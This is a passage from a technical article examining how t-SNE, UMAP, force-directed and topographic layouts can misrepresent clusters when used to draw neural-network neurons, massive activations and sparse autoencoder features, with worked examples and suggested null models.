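High-dimensional vectors are often close to this situation already. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2's residual stream, have cosines that typically differ from zero by about 0.04, so about 95 percent of the squared distances lie between 1.86 and 2.14. Li and Mossel (2026) show in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the constant 2 cancels. The affinities are therefore proportional to exp(cos/σ²), and only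 differences between cosines matter. Neighbors with cosines of 0.10 and 0.05 can get the same affinities as neighbors with cosines of 0.80 and 0.75, if the other cosines differ by the same amount. UMAP has the same property when its distance is 1 − cos, because subtracting ρ removes any constant. An island on either kind of map may consist of vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

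### What the exaggeration theorems prove

Bergam and colleagues measure how clustered a data set is with the *silhouette score*. For each point, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the closest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the data set's score is the average over all points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the clusters are barely separate. If all squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to 0.015.

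Their first theorem applies to any data set divided into two or more clusters of at least two points each. For any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's but which has exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity. These maps are all the arrangements at which the slope of the cost is zero, so the program would stop moving the points. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

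Conversely, a companion theorem shows that t-SNE can draw very different maps from nearly identical data. Any two maps it can produce for the same number of points can come from two data sets, one for each map, whose corresponding squared distances differ by as small a percentage as one likes.

The theorems show what is possible, but they do not give the probability that an ordinary data set behaves this way or that a particular run produces a particular map. The impostor may also need almost as many dimensions as it has points. The experiments give a better idea of how the problem looks in practice.

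To make one impostor dataset, Bergam and colleagues started with gene activity measurements from 2,638 cells, with 50 numbers per cell. They shrank the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed new coordinates that matched the resulting distances. t-SNE drew nearly indistinguishable pictures of the original and the impostor, although a table of the distances showed far weaker clusters in the impostor. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets but put them in different places. UMAP is not exactly invariant to this change because it subtracts a constant from ordinary distances, not squared ones.

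Many researchers reduce their data with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact invariance too, but Bergam and colleagues still found data sets with similar t-SNE plots and very different silhouette scores.

The impostor could reasonably be called clustered. Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbors, and a tree that merges the most similar points first has the same structure. The picture correctly shows which points belong together but exaggerates how strongly. Similarly, a map of neurons might make a real but faint tendency for some neurons to resemble one another look like a sharp division.

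### Two hundred equidistant points and one poison point

No such tendency exists when the points are exactly equidistant. Every affinity is then equal, whatever the width, and Li and Mossel prove that for more than three points, the two-dimensional map with the lowest loss puts them all in the same spot. That map would correctly show no separate groups.

Tiny differences in distance can change a t-SNE picture, because the perplexity setting requires the program to find neighbors for every point. At a perplexity of 30, the program narrows the kernel until each point gives most of its affinity to a small fraction of the others, even if they are closer by only a fraction of a percent. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated the effect by starting with 200 points, all one unit apart, and making slightly altered versions. Corresponding squared distances in any two versions differed by at most 1 percent,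 yet t-SNE produced strikingly different pictures. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the same data. However, they designed the changes to have this effect, so the experiment does not show what random noise of the same size would do.

Adding one point can also make real clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a "poison point" at the average of all the data, the clusters vanished. The same happened with 5,000 points.

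This happens because in so many dimensions, two random points lie in almost perpendicular directions from the center. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between them is about twice the squared distance from either one to the center. The poison point is at the center, so it is only about 71 percent as far from a typical point as that point's other neighbors are, and it becomes the nearest neighbor of most of the data. At a perplexity of 1, where each point's affinity goes entirely to its nearest neighbor, the researchers prove that this can make clustered data (with a silhouette score of 0.42) indistinguishable from completely unclustered data.

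UMAP is less sensitive than t-SNE to a single poison point, but several can change the shape of its clusters considerably. Adding 220 poison points to a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles halved the t-SNE map's silhouette score for the articles' topics.

t-SNE also hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any data and any perplexity, it places an outlier no farther from the remaining points than about 3.3 times their diameter (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1), plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. In practice, they seldom saw a ratio above 0.2. Each point's affinities add up to 1 however far it is from the others, so t-SNE pulls it toward them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. UMAP hides outliers too, but tends to place them deep inside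 clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge. A neuron unlike any other in its layer could therefore look like an ordinary member of a cluster on either map.

### Why neighbor methods still work

The same invariance is part of what makes t-SNE useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, much like the private coordinates described above, so it has little effect on the t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues tested t-SNE on two bell-shaped clouds of points in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more nearly equal, but t-SNE still showed both clusters, which were real. Nearly equal distances therefore don't prove that the islands are false.

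Other researchers have proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are already far enough apart, and Li and Mossel describe two such results. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that the points of each cluster draw together exponentially fast during early exaggeration, and Arora, Hu and Kothari showed that spherical, well-separated clusters are apart by the end of that stage. Both proofs require an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, while programs commonly use 12, and neither covers the many ordinary steps that follow. More importantly for reading a map, both theorems assume that the data has clusters, so they can't be used to infer clusters in the data from clusters in the picture.

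The methods are best at keeping close neighbors together. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on 6,000 images of handwritten digits by guessing each image's digit from the image nearest to it. The error rate was 5.75 percent with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13 percent with only the two map coordinates.

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets and found that t-SNE preserved local structure best, while PCA and a method that tries to match all distances preserved global structure best. On 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, t-SNE and UMAP drew clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. The first two principal components accounted for less than 7 percent of the variation, and a plot of them showed no clear clusters.

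### Measuring neighbor preservation

The simplest scores are *precision*, the share of a point's map neighbors that are also its neighbors in the data, and *recall*, the share of its data neighbors that are also its neighbors on the map. *Trustworthiness* and *continuity* also account for the size of each error. Trustworthiness falls when a point's map neighbors rank far down its list of nearest neighbors in the data, and continuity falls when its data neighbors rank far down its list on the map.

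Suppose points B to K are labeled in order of their distance from point A in the data, nearest first. On the map, the order is different and begins B, C, J, E, D. A's three nearest neighbors are B, C and D in the data, and B, C and J on the map. Two of the three match, so precision and recall are both 0.67. If we count five neighbors on the map but still three in the data, D is included and recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 0.6.

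With three neighbors, A's trustworthiness is 1 − 6/18 = 0.67. The 6 is there because the intruder J ranks ninth by distance from A in the data, six places too low. The 18 is the worst possible total, which occurs when A's map neighbors are the three points farthest from A in the data, which are five, six and seven places too low. A's continuity is 1 − 2/18 = 0.89, because the missing neighbor D ranks fifth on the map, two places too low. The scores for a whole map average these values over all points.

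*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) reports that t-SNE generally scores higher than UMAP on trustworthiness and continuity. Adding noise substantially lowered both methods' scores on a data set from the worm *C. elegans*.

None of these scores can detect exaggerated clusters. They depend only on the order of the distances, which is the same in an impostor data set as in the original, so the same map gets the same score for both. The silhouette score would reveal the difference, but only if researchers compute it from the original vectors, not the map.

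In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) suggest a related check. They adapt precision and recall to compare known labels with the weighted neighbor graph before any program lays it out. If the graph links items with different labels about as strongly as items with the same label, the problem is in the data or the neighbor settings. If the graph separates the labels well but the picture does not, the problem is in the layout.

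### Sizes, gaps and distances on the map

A cluster's size in the plot is weak evidence of how varied its members are. Both methods adapt their kernel widths to local density, so a tight group and a loose one with the same number of points can cover similar areas.

A gap between clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot means that few strong neighbor links cross it, but its width does not show how different the two sides are. The gap can also hide intermediate cases. De Bodt and colleagues plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations and pointed out that someone with parents from two continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A neuron that responds to both code and mathematics could also end up inside one cluster, making the two clusters look more separate than they are.

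Distances between islands are the least reliable part of a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Coda and colleagues generated ten clusters that were all equally far apart in ten dimensions, and t-SNE arranged some of them in a ring around the others, so some pairs looked much closer than others. With a random start, the relative positions of clusters can be meaningless even when the clusters are real. Starting from the first two principal components may help, but ten clusters cannot all be equally far apart in a plane.

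The settings also affect what appears. McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on random colors spread evenly through a cube, and with few neighbors per point, the plot showed structure that the data did not have. They compare this to seeing constellations among the stars and say the risk is greatest with small, noisy samples. They call UMAP's min-dist setting "an essentially aesthetic parameter". Van der Hoorn and colleagues note that published guidelines for choosing t-SNE's perplexity sometimes contradict each other.

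Repeating a run from several random starts shows which clusters depend on the starting positions. It does not rule out that the map exaggerates the clusters, because nearly unclustered data can produce the same stable ones. Comparing the map with a null model is more informative. The null model could be an equal number of random vectors with the same dimension and overall spread as the neurons or features, mapped with the same settings.

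## One layer drawn in index order and in eleven computed layouts

The simplest drawing of a layer colors each neuron by its activation and lines the neurons up in index order, the order in which the computer stores them, so it needs no layout program. One such image shows all of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta, as it processes a short prompt such as "2+2=". The left side shows the attention patterns of the model's 32 layers, and the right side shows 64 rows that alternate between the residual stream and the hidden neurons of the feed-forward blocks.

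The residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and each hidden layer has 11,008 neurons, but the image is only 1,000 pixels wide. *Max-pooling* made them fit by splitting each row into runs of adjacent columns and keeping only the largest value in each run. Each pixel therefore represents at least four residual-stream coordinates or eleven hidden neurons.

Because the runs follow index order, even the number of bright pixels is partly arbitrary. If each pixel shows the larger activation in a pair, four neurons with activations of 9, 0, 8 and 0 give two bright pixels, but in the order 9, 8, 0, 0 they give only one. Longer runs also make a row look more active. If all values came from the same bell curve, the largest of four would average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of eleven would average 1.6.

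### Marks that survive a shuffle

Shuffling the columns, along with the matching weights, shows which marks could mean something. In the residual stream, all blocks share the same coordinates, so every row must be shuffled the same way. A vertical line through many rows would move sideways but remain a line, while a clump of bright neighboring columns would break up. Each layer's hidden neurons can be shuffled separately, so even a vertical alignment between two of their rows is a coincidence.

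The strongest vertical lines come from *massive activations*, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. These are values above 100 that are also around 1,000 times the median size or more. In Llama-2-7B, they occur at only two residual-stream coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so they would form two thin lines down most of the residual-stream rows in any drawing that includes the first token. (The large query and key values described earlier are a separate phenomenon inside attention heads.)

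The drawing method can still hide or exaggerate these lines. The two values largest in magnitude average about +2,557 and −1,507, so max-pooling that keeps the signs would replace the negative one with a small value from a neighboring column. The color scale also matters, because 256 shades spaced evenly from 0 to 2,600 would give the same shade to all but about 100 of the roughly 40,000 values in one of Sun and Chen's examples.

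*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the massive activations in Llama-2-7B to the feed-forward block of layer 2. They persist in the residual stream until the feed-forward block of layer 31 adds nearly opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that massive activations also start at a single layer in other model families. In Qwen3-4B, they start at layer 7.

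The lines carry almost no information about the prompt. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 tokens in first position, 31,887 of them produced massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies a fixed linear map to it, regardless of the tokens that follow. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the normalized vectors of such tokens with stored averages, and the model performed as well as before.

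Even so, Llama-2-7B cannot work without them. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set the massive activations to zero, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,976.89. (Perplexity here measures how badly a model predicts text, not the t-SNE setting.) Setting them to their average value left perplexity at 5.13. As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of ordinary activations, which did no harm.

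But a bright line is not always this important. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations in Microsoft's Phi-4 raised its perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23. Transformers can also work without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalization step after each block, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8.

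Conversely, a coordinate can be important without standing out much. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input coordinate, 894, triggers the massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B. Its value was only 8.8 in their example, while the activations it triggers can reach about 400. When they fed the feed-forward block random numbers, moving the largest one to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

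The lines are also narrow only in the model's own coordinates. A random rotation of the residual stream need not change the model's function, but it would spread a single value of 2,600 over all 4,096 coordinates, at a typical size of about 41. The line would then disappear into the background.

### Eleven ways to place 128 neurons

Index order does not help a viewer find hidden neurons that respond alike. Krug and Stober (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, called this order "uninformative". They arranged a speech recognizer's filters (pattern detectors applied across the whole input) on a grid and trained it with a penalty that made neighboring filters similar. Even then, the activations did not look like a map until Krug and Stober averaged them over 3 by 3 blocks.

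In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022), Krug, Ratul and colleagues computed positions for the neurons of a trained network without changing the network. They wanted pictures like those from electroencephalography (EEG), which show electrical activity across the scalp as smooth patches of color on a round head.

Their main test used a small network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, trained to recognize handwritten digits. For each neuron, they computed the average activation on each digit and subtracted the average over all ten digits. For example, a neuron that averages 4 on zeros and 1 on every other digit has an overall average of 1.3, so its profile is +2.7 for zeros and −0.3 for each of the other nine digits. The only input to the layout programs is a table of all the neurons' profiles, with 10 rows and 128 columns.

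This averaging loses information about whether two neurons are active together. If one neuron responds only to slanted 7s and another only to upright 7s, they are never active on the same image, but they can have identical profiles. Every layout based on similarity would tend to put them side by side.

Krug and colleagues compared six basic layouts:

- The self-organizing map (SOM) had a 12 by 12 grid. Each neuron went to the grid position whose prototype was closest to its profile, and neurons that landed on the same position were spread around a small circle.
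- The graph layout linked the most similar 7.5 percent of neuron pairs, about 610 of 8,128, and added links where needed to join separate pieces. A standard program then drew the graph by pulling linked neurons together and pushing all neurons apart.
- Three layouts came from PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. The PCA layout used the first two principal components as its axes, and t-SNE started from that layout.
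- Particle swarm optimization (PSO) treated the neurons as particles that move under two forces. A *global* force pulls neurons with similar profiles together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. A *local* force, which ignores the profiles, spreads the neurons evenly.

The local force between two particles at distance d on the map is

f = 1.5 / (d + 1)³ − 15 e^(−d/2)

The first term pulls the particles together and the second pushes them apart. The particles repel each other at distances below about 24 units and attract weakly beyond that, so the neurons settle into a round, evenly filled disk. The PSO layout runs for 1,000 steps and shifts gradually from the global force to the local one. By Krug and colleagues' formula, the two forces have equal weight after about 333 steps, so even spacing has more weight than similarity during the last two-thirds of the run.

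The other five layouts are hybrids. Each starts from one of the SOM, graph, PCA, t-SNE or UMAP layouts and then applies only the local force. The spreading step removes the gaps that t-SNE and UMAP leave between clusters, including any gaps that reflect a real difference between groups of neurons.

### Colors between the neurons

Krug and colleagues colored each digit's map using that digit's row of the table. Red means a neuron is more active than its average over all digits, blue means less active, and white means no difference. They then filled in a 100 by 100 pixel image by *linear interpolation*, which blends the colors of nearby neurons according to distance. A round map has about 7,850 pixels inside its circle, or roughly 61 for each of the 128 neurons, so nearly all of the picture is interpolated.

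Interpolation in an EEG map estimates the voltage of the scalp between electrodes, but nothing exists between two neurons of a fully connected layer. A white band between a red region and a blue one may contain no neurons and appear only because the color scale passes through white between the two colors. Such a band looks the same as a group of neurons that respond equally to all digits or never become active.

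Interpolation can also change how large a region looks. Suppose five blue neurons sit at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and two equally strong red ones sit at 6 and 16. The color changes at position 5, so red covers 11 of the 16 units, or 69 percent, although only 29 percent of the neurons are red. Krug and colleagues found this problem in their t-SNE map for the digit 0, where gaps enlarged the red region and falsely made it look as if most neurons were highly active.

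The SOM was the only layout that split sets of co-active neurons into several regions, because it does not penalize placing similar neurons far apart. A viewer could mistake the pieces for separate groups with different roles.

### Scores that reward smooth pictures

Krug and colleagues chose layouts for the numerical comparison by eye, looking for round maps with no empty areas and with continuous regions of similar activity. The PSO layout and the five hybrids met these criteria best, which is unsurprising because the local force produces round, gap-free maps. The researchers left plain t-SNE and UMAP out of the comparison.

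That comparison used two kinds of scores. One measured how much an image changed when the researchers blurred it, or shrank it and enlarged it again. Less change meant higher quality. The other measured the number and average size of the strongly colored red and blue regions, and a few large regions meant higher quality. The baseline was a layout that started with random positions and used only the local force. The researchers computed each layout 100 times.

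On the digit network, UMAP and t-SNE, each followed by spreading, scored best on every measure. They were about equal on the blurring and shrinking tests, but UMAP with spreading did clearly better on the number and size of regions. The SOM, graph and PCA hybrids scored in the middle, and plain PSO scored as badly as the baseline. On a convolutional network trained on the same digits, UMAP with spreading ranked first on every measure, while the t-SNE hybrid often scored below the SOM and PCA hybrids. Krug and colleagues therefore chose UMAP with spreading for their applications.

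This is good evidence about which layout gives the smoothest pictures, but not that the network has regions. The layout programs put neurons with similar profiles close together, and the colors come from the same profiles. For any two neurons with profiles a and b, and any digit k,

|aₖ − bₖ| ≤ ‖a − b‖

The left side is the difference between their values for one digit, and the right side is the distance between their whole profiles. If two profiles are 0.2 apart, the neurons cannot differ by more than 0.2 on any digit, so they have nearly the same color in all ten maps. A layout that puts such neurons together will produce smooth regions whatever the neurons do in the network.

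The random baseline cannot rule this out, because it does not group similar neurons. A better null model would shuffle each row of the table separately, so that the ten values in a neuron's profile came from ten unrelated neurons, and then run UMAP and the spreading step on the result. UMAP would still place similar profiles near each other, so any extra smoothness in the original map compared with the shuffled one would reflect how the neurons' preferences for different classes are related.

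The same circularity affects the maps that Krug and colleagues made of a network during training. They saved the digit network after each of 1,875 batches of images, computed a layout from the final state, and used that layout to map the earlier states. Shapes appeared after about 20 batches, became more detailed after about 120, and changed little after about 500. The fixed layout makes it easy to follow each neuron, but it favors the final state. An earlier state could look disorderly in this layout even if it would form equally smooth regions in a layout computed from that state.

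In a follow-up paper, *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps* (2023), Krug, Olson and Stober say that their scores measure "only the visual quality" and not the quality of the activations. They drew several maps by hand, decided which looked good, and picked the score that agreed best with their judgment. That score rewards large regions with simple outlines.

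### Comparing classes and finding wrong labels

Because every class uses the same layout, a viewer can compare two classes by looking at the same places in two maps, whether or not the regions are functional units. Krug and colleagues argue that these comparisons give people without machine learning expertise an overview of what a layer distinguishes and can help them find labeling errors or bias.

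In one demonstration, they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, and then changed the labels of 90 percent of the T-shirts in the test data to "trouser". They sorted the test pictures into 20 groups, by label and by whether the network's answer matched the label, and made a map for each group. The map for apparently misclassified "trousers" looked very similar to the map for correctly classified T-shirts, so a viewer could infer that the pictures were mislabeled T-shirts.

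The evidence in this case is the similarity between two sets of 128 numbers, which is the same however the neurons are ordered. Krug and colleagues also computed the similarities between groups directly and displayed them as a tree beside the maps. The layout may make the match easier to see, but they did not test whether it helps people find such errors faster or more reliably. They also knew in advance which error to look for.

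When they mislabeled 90 percent of the zeros in the digit network's training data as ones, correctly and wrongly classified zeros instead had similar maps. They point out that the same pattern can appear when a network cannot tell two classes apart, such as sneakers and ankle boots. A map can suggest where to look for a problem, but someone still has to inspect the data.

### Faces, and the step to transformers

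In the group's later work on bias in image classifiers, Krug, Olson and Stober mapped the filters of VGG16, an older classifier, using photographs of faces grouped by race, age or gender. They improved on the earlier comparisons by also making maps for groups of randomly chosen faces. The maps for the random groups had paler colors and differed less from one another, which is reasonable evidence that the network's activations distinguish the real groups. It does not show that filters close together on the map share a function.

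Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, divided the faces into 126 combinations of race, age and gender and tested three networks. They compared the maps with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to identify the group from a layer's activations. Both methods suggested that the networks encode age strongly, but they did not always agree. In VGG16, the probe misclassified about 6 percent of the white men over 70 as Indian men over 70, although the two groups' maps were not especially similar. The probes were also much less accurate on new faces than on their training faces, so they are an imperfect check on the maps.

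All three networks were convolutional, and Krug and Stober name vision transformers as future work. Applying the method to a language model would raise new problems. A hidden layer of Llama-2-7B has more neurons than a 100 by 100 image has pixels, so the picture would have to leave some neurons out or blend them together. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the ten digits. Tokens could be grouped by language, topic or part of speech, and each grouping would give a neuron a different profile and therefore different neighbors.

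Some pictures of transformers do not place neurons at all. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) uses PCA and UMAP to plot vectors that GPT-2 and Llama models compute as they process tokens, with one point for each vector. In the middle layers, the outputs of attention blocks and feed-forward blocks form clearly separate groups. Like the map of AlexNet's responses, this picture does not depend on index order.

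## Two-dimensional maps of sparse autoencoder features

Researchers also draw maps of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Each feature has a *decoder vector*, the direction that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. The cosine of the angle between two features' decoder vectors measures how similar the features are, and a program such as UMAP uses these similarities to place the features on a page.

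The AI company Anthropic published well-known early examples of these maps. In 2023, its researchers trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the hidden neurons of a one-layer transformer and plotted all their features together. Features for Arabic script formed one tight cluster, and features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, formed another. The smallest SAE had one base64 feature, which the larger ones split into several more specific features. Plotting three SAEs together makes such clusters more likely, because a feature that all three have learned appears as three nearly identical points.

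In 2024, Anthropic's researchers did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet and SAEs of up to 34 million features. They described the "neighborhood" of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which included features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe were farther away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries were farther still.

### Neighbors in the full space and on the page

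The Anthropic researchers measured closeness in these neighborhoods by the cosine between full decoder vectors, which does not require a map. Distance in a UMAP plot is a less reliable measure of closeness, because UMAP has to fit thousands of dimensions into two.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two features related to music albums in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. The features were each other's nearest neighbors in the full space, but the UMAP plot distorted their closeness. The researchers therefore added a second view, a ball mapper graph. The program picks some features as centers and draws a ball of fixed radius around each in the full space, so that the balls together cover every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature.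 Features in the same node are close in the full space, wherever the node appears on the screen. The user has to choose the radius, or a limit on how many features a node may hold.

Even a true neighbor by cosine similarity can have an unrelated meaning. When Yan and colleagues searched Gemma's layers for "fox", they kept finding features for Fox News, whose nearest neighbor was a feature for wolves, although the broadcaster has only its name in common with foxes.

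### A structureless cloud of gene features

Biology provides one test of whether such maps show organization. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Their tokens are genes, and each input represents a cell. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on the residual stream of every layer of both models, producing an atlas of 82,525 active features across Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 across scGPT's 12. Each Geneformer SAE had 4,608 features, of which 32 could be active on any one token.

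Many of the features respond to recognizable groups of genes, such as those for cell division. About half of Geneformer's features matched at least one entry in five databases of gene functions and interactions. But when Kendiukhov plotted the decoder vectors with UMAP, every plot was a structureless cloud.

Kendiukhov's explanation is that the decoder vectors are "quasi-orthogonal by design", or nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0007. This average is weak evidence, because positive and negative cosines cancel and a few very similar neighbors hardly affect it. Suppose the 4,608 features formed the tightest possible clusters, 1,152 groups of four identical vectors, with all the groups perpendicular to one another. Each feature would have a cosine of 1 with three others and 0 with the remaining 4,604, so the average would be 3/4,607, which also rounds to 0.0007.

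Average absolute cosines are more informative, because they do not cancel. For random directions in d dimensions, the expected value is about

√(2 / πd)

which is 0.024 for Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions. Kendiukhov reports 0.033 to 0.040, depending on the layer, or 40 to 70 percent more. The vectors are nearly perpendicular in the everyday sense, but they are less evenly spread than random ones. Random directions would have equally large cosines in a space of only about 400 to 585 dimensions. In scGPT, which has 512 dimensions, the random value is 0.035 and the reported values are 0.038 to 0.049.

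A likely reason is that the activations are concentrated in part of the space. In Geneformer, fifty directions account for 31 to 38 percent of their variance, compared with 4 percent if they varied equally in all directions. The training loss also measured only reconstruction error and did not reward perpendicular decoder vectors, so "by design" is too strong.

UMAP with cosine distance ignores any constant added to all distances, so it can draw nearly perpendicular vectors as islands rather than a cloud. The clouds in this case suggest that links between nearest neighbors did not divide the features into separate groups.

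A scattered plot is hard to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, uses UMAP plots of decoder vectors to judge how a model organizes psychological topics. It treats nearby features as a sign of selective representations, and dispersed ones as a sign that features mix several meanings. But Geneformer's features were also dispersed, and many of them had an identifiable biological subject.

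### Linking features that are active together

Kendiukhov then compared the same features by when they were active instead of by direction. The measure was *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i) is the share of tokens on which feature i is active, and P(i, j) is the share on which features i and j are both active. If two features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, they would coincide on 0.01 percent by chance. If they coincide on 0.08 percent, eight times as often, their PMI is 3. A PMI of 0 means they coincide as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they coincide less often.

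PMI can be very high for rare features. Two features that are each active on 10 of 4 million tokens and coincide once have a PMI of 15.3. To exclude chance overlaps, Kendiukhov linked two features only if their PMI exceeded 99.9 percent of the values produced by random shuffling. If that threshold applied to each pair separately, the roughly 10.6 million pairs in a layer would produce about 10,600 links by chance. The actual graphs had 328,000 to 446,000 links, so most links reflect a real tendency for the two features to be active together.

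However, this tendency may arise only because linked features respond to overlapping lists of genes. Two features are active together only if they respond to the same gene in the same cell. In layer 0, for example, a feature for cell division and another for separating chromosomes both have CDK1 among their strongest genes.

### Dividing the graph into modules

Kendiukhov divided each layer's graph into modules with the *Leiden algorithm*, which looks for groups of nodes with many links inside and few between them. It starts with each node in its own group and moves nodes between groups when this raises a score. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. The usual score is *modularity*:

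Q = Σ [ Lc / L − (Dc / 2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the graph, Lc is the number inside group c, and Dc is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. The first term is the share of links inside the group, and the second is the share expected if links joined nodes at random.

Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in total. If each triangle is a group, Lc is 3 and Dc is 7 for both, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes in one group gives a Q of 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm would keep the triangles in separate groups.

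This method found 141 modules across all layers of Geneformer and 76 across all layers of scGPT. Each Geneformer layer had only 6 to 12. The six in layer 0 matched the broad subjects of cell division, immune signaling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control and the cell's skeleton. Since each layer was analyzed separately, the same subject could be counted many times.

The modules are also large, averaging 763 features in layer 0, and together they contain 96.0 to 99.5 percent of the active features in each layer. Kendiukhov acknowledges that with so few modules covering nearly everything, it "may be nearly unavoidable" for two features to share one. Finding modules is not remarkable in itself, because Leiden also divides random graphs into groups. It would be useful to compare the graph's modularity with that of a null model in which the links are rewired at random but each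 feature keeps its number of links.

Kendiukhov plotted the features by their database labels and found that small clusters partly matched the modules, and offered this as independent support. But the labels come from the 20 genes on which each feature is most active, so they depend on the same activity as the PMI links. The plot is a reasonable check on whether the modules have recognizable subjects, but it is not independent evidence that the modules exist.

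### Why the modules look separate

To draw the modules, Kendiukhov used *force-directed layout*, in which linked nodes attract each other and all nodes repel each other. The program moves the nodes until the forces roughly balance, so groups with many internal links contract and poorly connected groups drift apart.

Noack (2008), in *Modularity clustering is force-directed layout*, worked out how far. In the common Fruchterman–Reingold version, which Kendiukhov used, attraction grows with the square of distance and repulsion is inversely proportional to distance. If two groups have a share s of all the possible links between them, the forces balance at a distance of about

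d = s^(−1/3)

The formula is exact for two nodes and approximate for groups. Two groups with every possible link between them would be 1 unit apart. With one-eighth of those links they would be 2 units apart, and with one-thousandth, 10 units. Distances therefore change slowly with the number of links, and Noack notes that this layout often fails to separate communities clearly. But if there are no links at all, nothing holds the groups together, and only the program's stopping rule or the edge of the page limits how far apart they move.

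Kendiukhov's drawings used only the links inside modules. With no links between modules to pull them together, the modules were certain to separate. The same program would draw separate communities from a random graph if someone divided it into eight arbitrary groups and removed the links between them. Features that belong to no module have no links in such a drawing, so their position near the center does not mean that they connect the modules.

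Even a drawing with all the links would not be an independent check on Leiden. Noack proved that modularity is a special case of the quantity that force-directed programs minimize. The two are the same, apart from constant factors, when each group occupies a single point and all the points are one unit apart. A layout and a Leiden division of the same graph should therefore tend to agree, so any evidence for the modules has to come from the PMI links.

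### What happens when features are removed

Kendiukhov also tested what some of the features do by setting them to zero, one at a time, in layer 11 of Geneformer. He measured how much the model's output changed for genes that matched the feature's database label and for all other genes. *Specificity* was the change for matching genes divided by the change for the others. Across 50 features with many labels, the median specificity was 2.36, and 30 features scored above 2.

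The highest score was 114.5, for a feature related to cell differentiation, mainly because removing the feature barely affected other genes. The changes were −0.208 for matching genes and about +0.002 for the rest. Removing a feature related to cell division had a far larger effect on its matching genes, −2.799, but that feature scored only 7.6 because removing it also affected other genes. Part of the specificity may also result from how features are labeled, since a feature's label comes from the genes on which it is active, and removing the feature most directly affects those same genes.

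The same test on scGPT gave a median of 0.98, with no feature above 2. Kendiukhov thinks this probably underestimates the effect, because the experiment had to replace the genes' actual activity levels with a constant.

Because these experiments test single features, they would give the same results if Leiden had grouped the features differently. To test a module, researchers could remove many of its features at once and compare the damage with that from removing equally active features from several modules.

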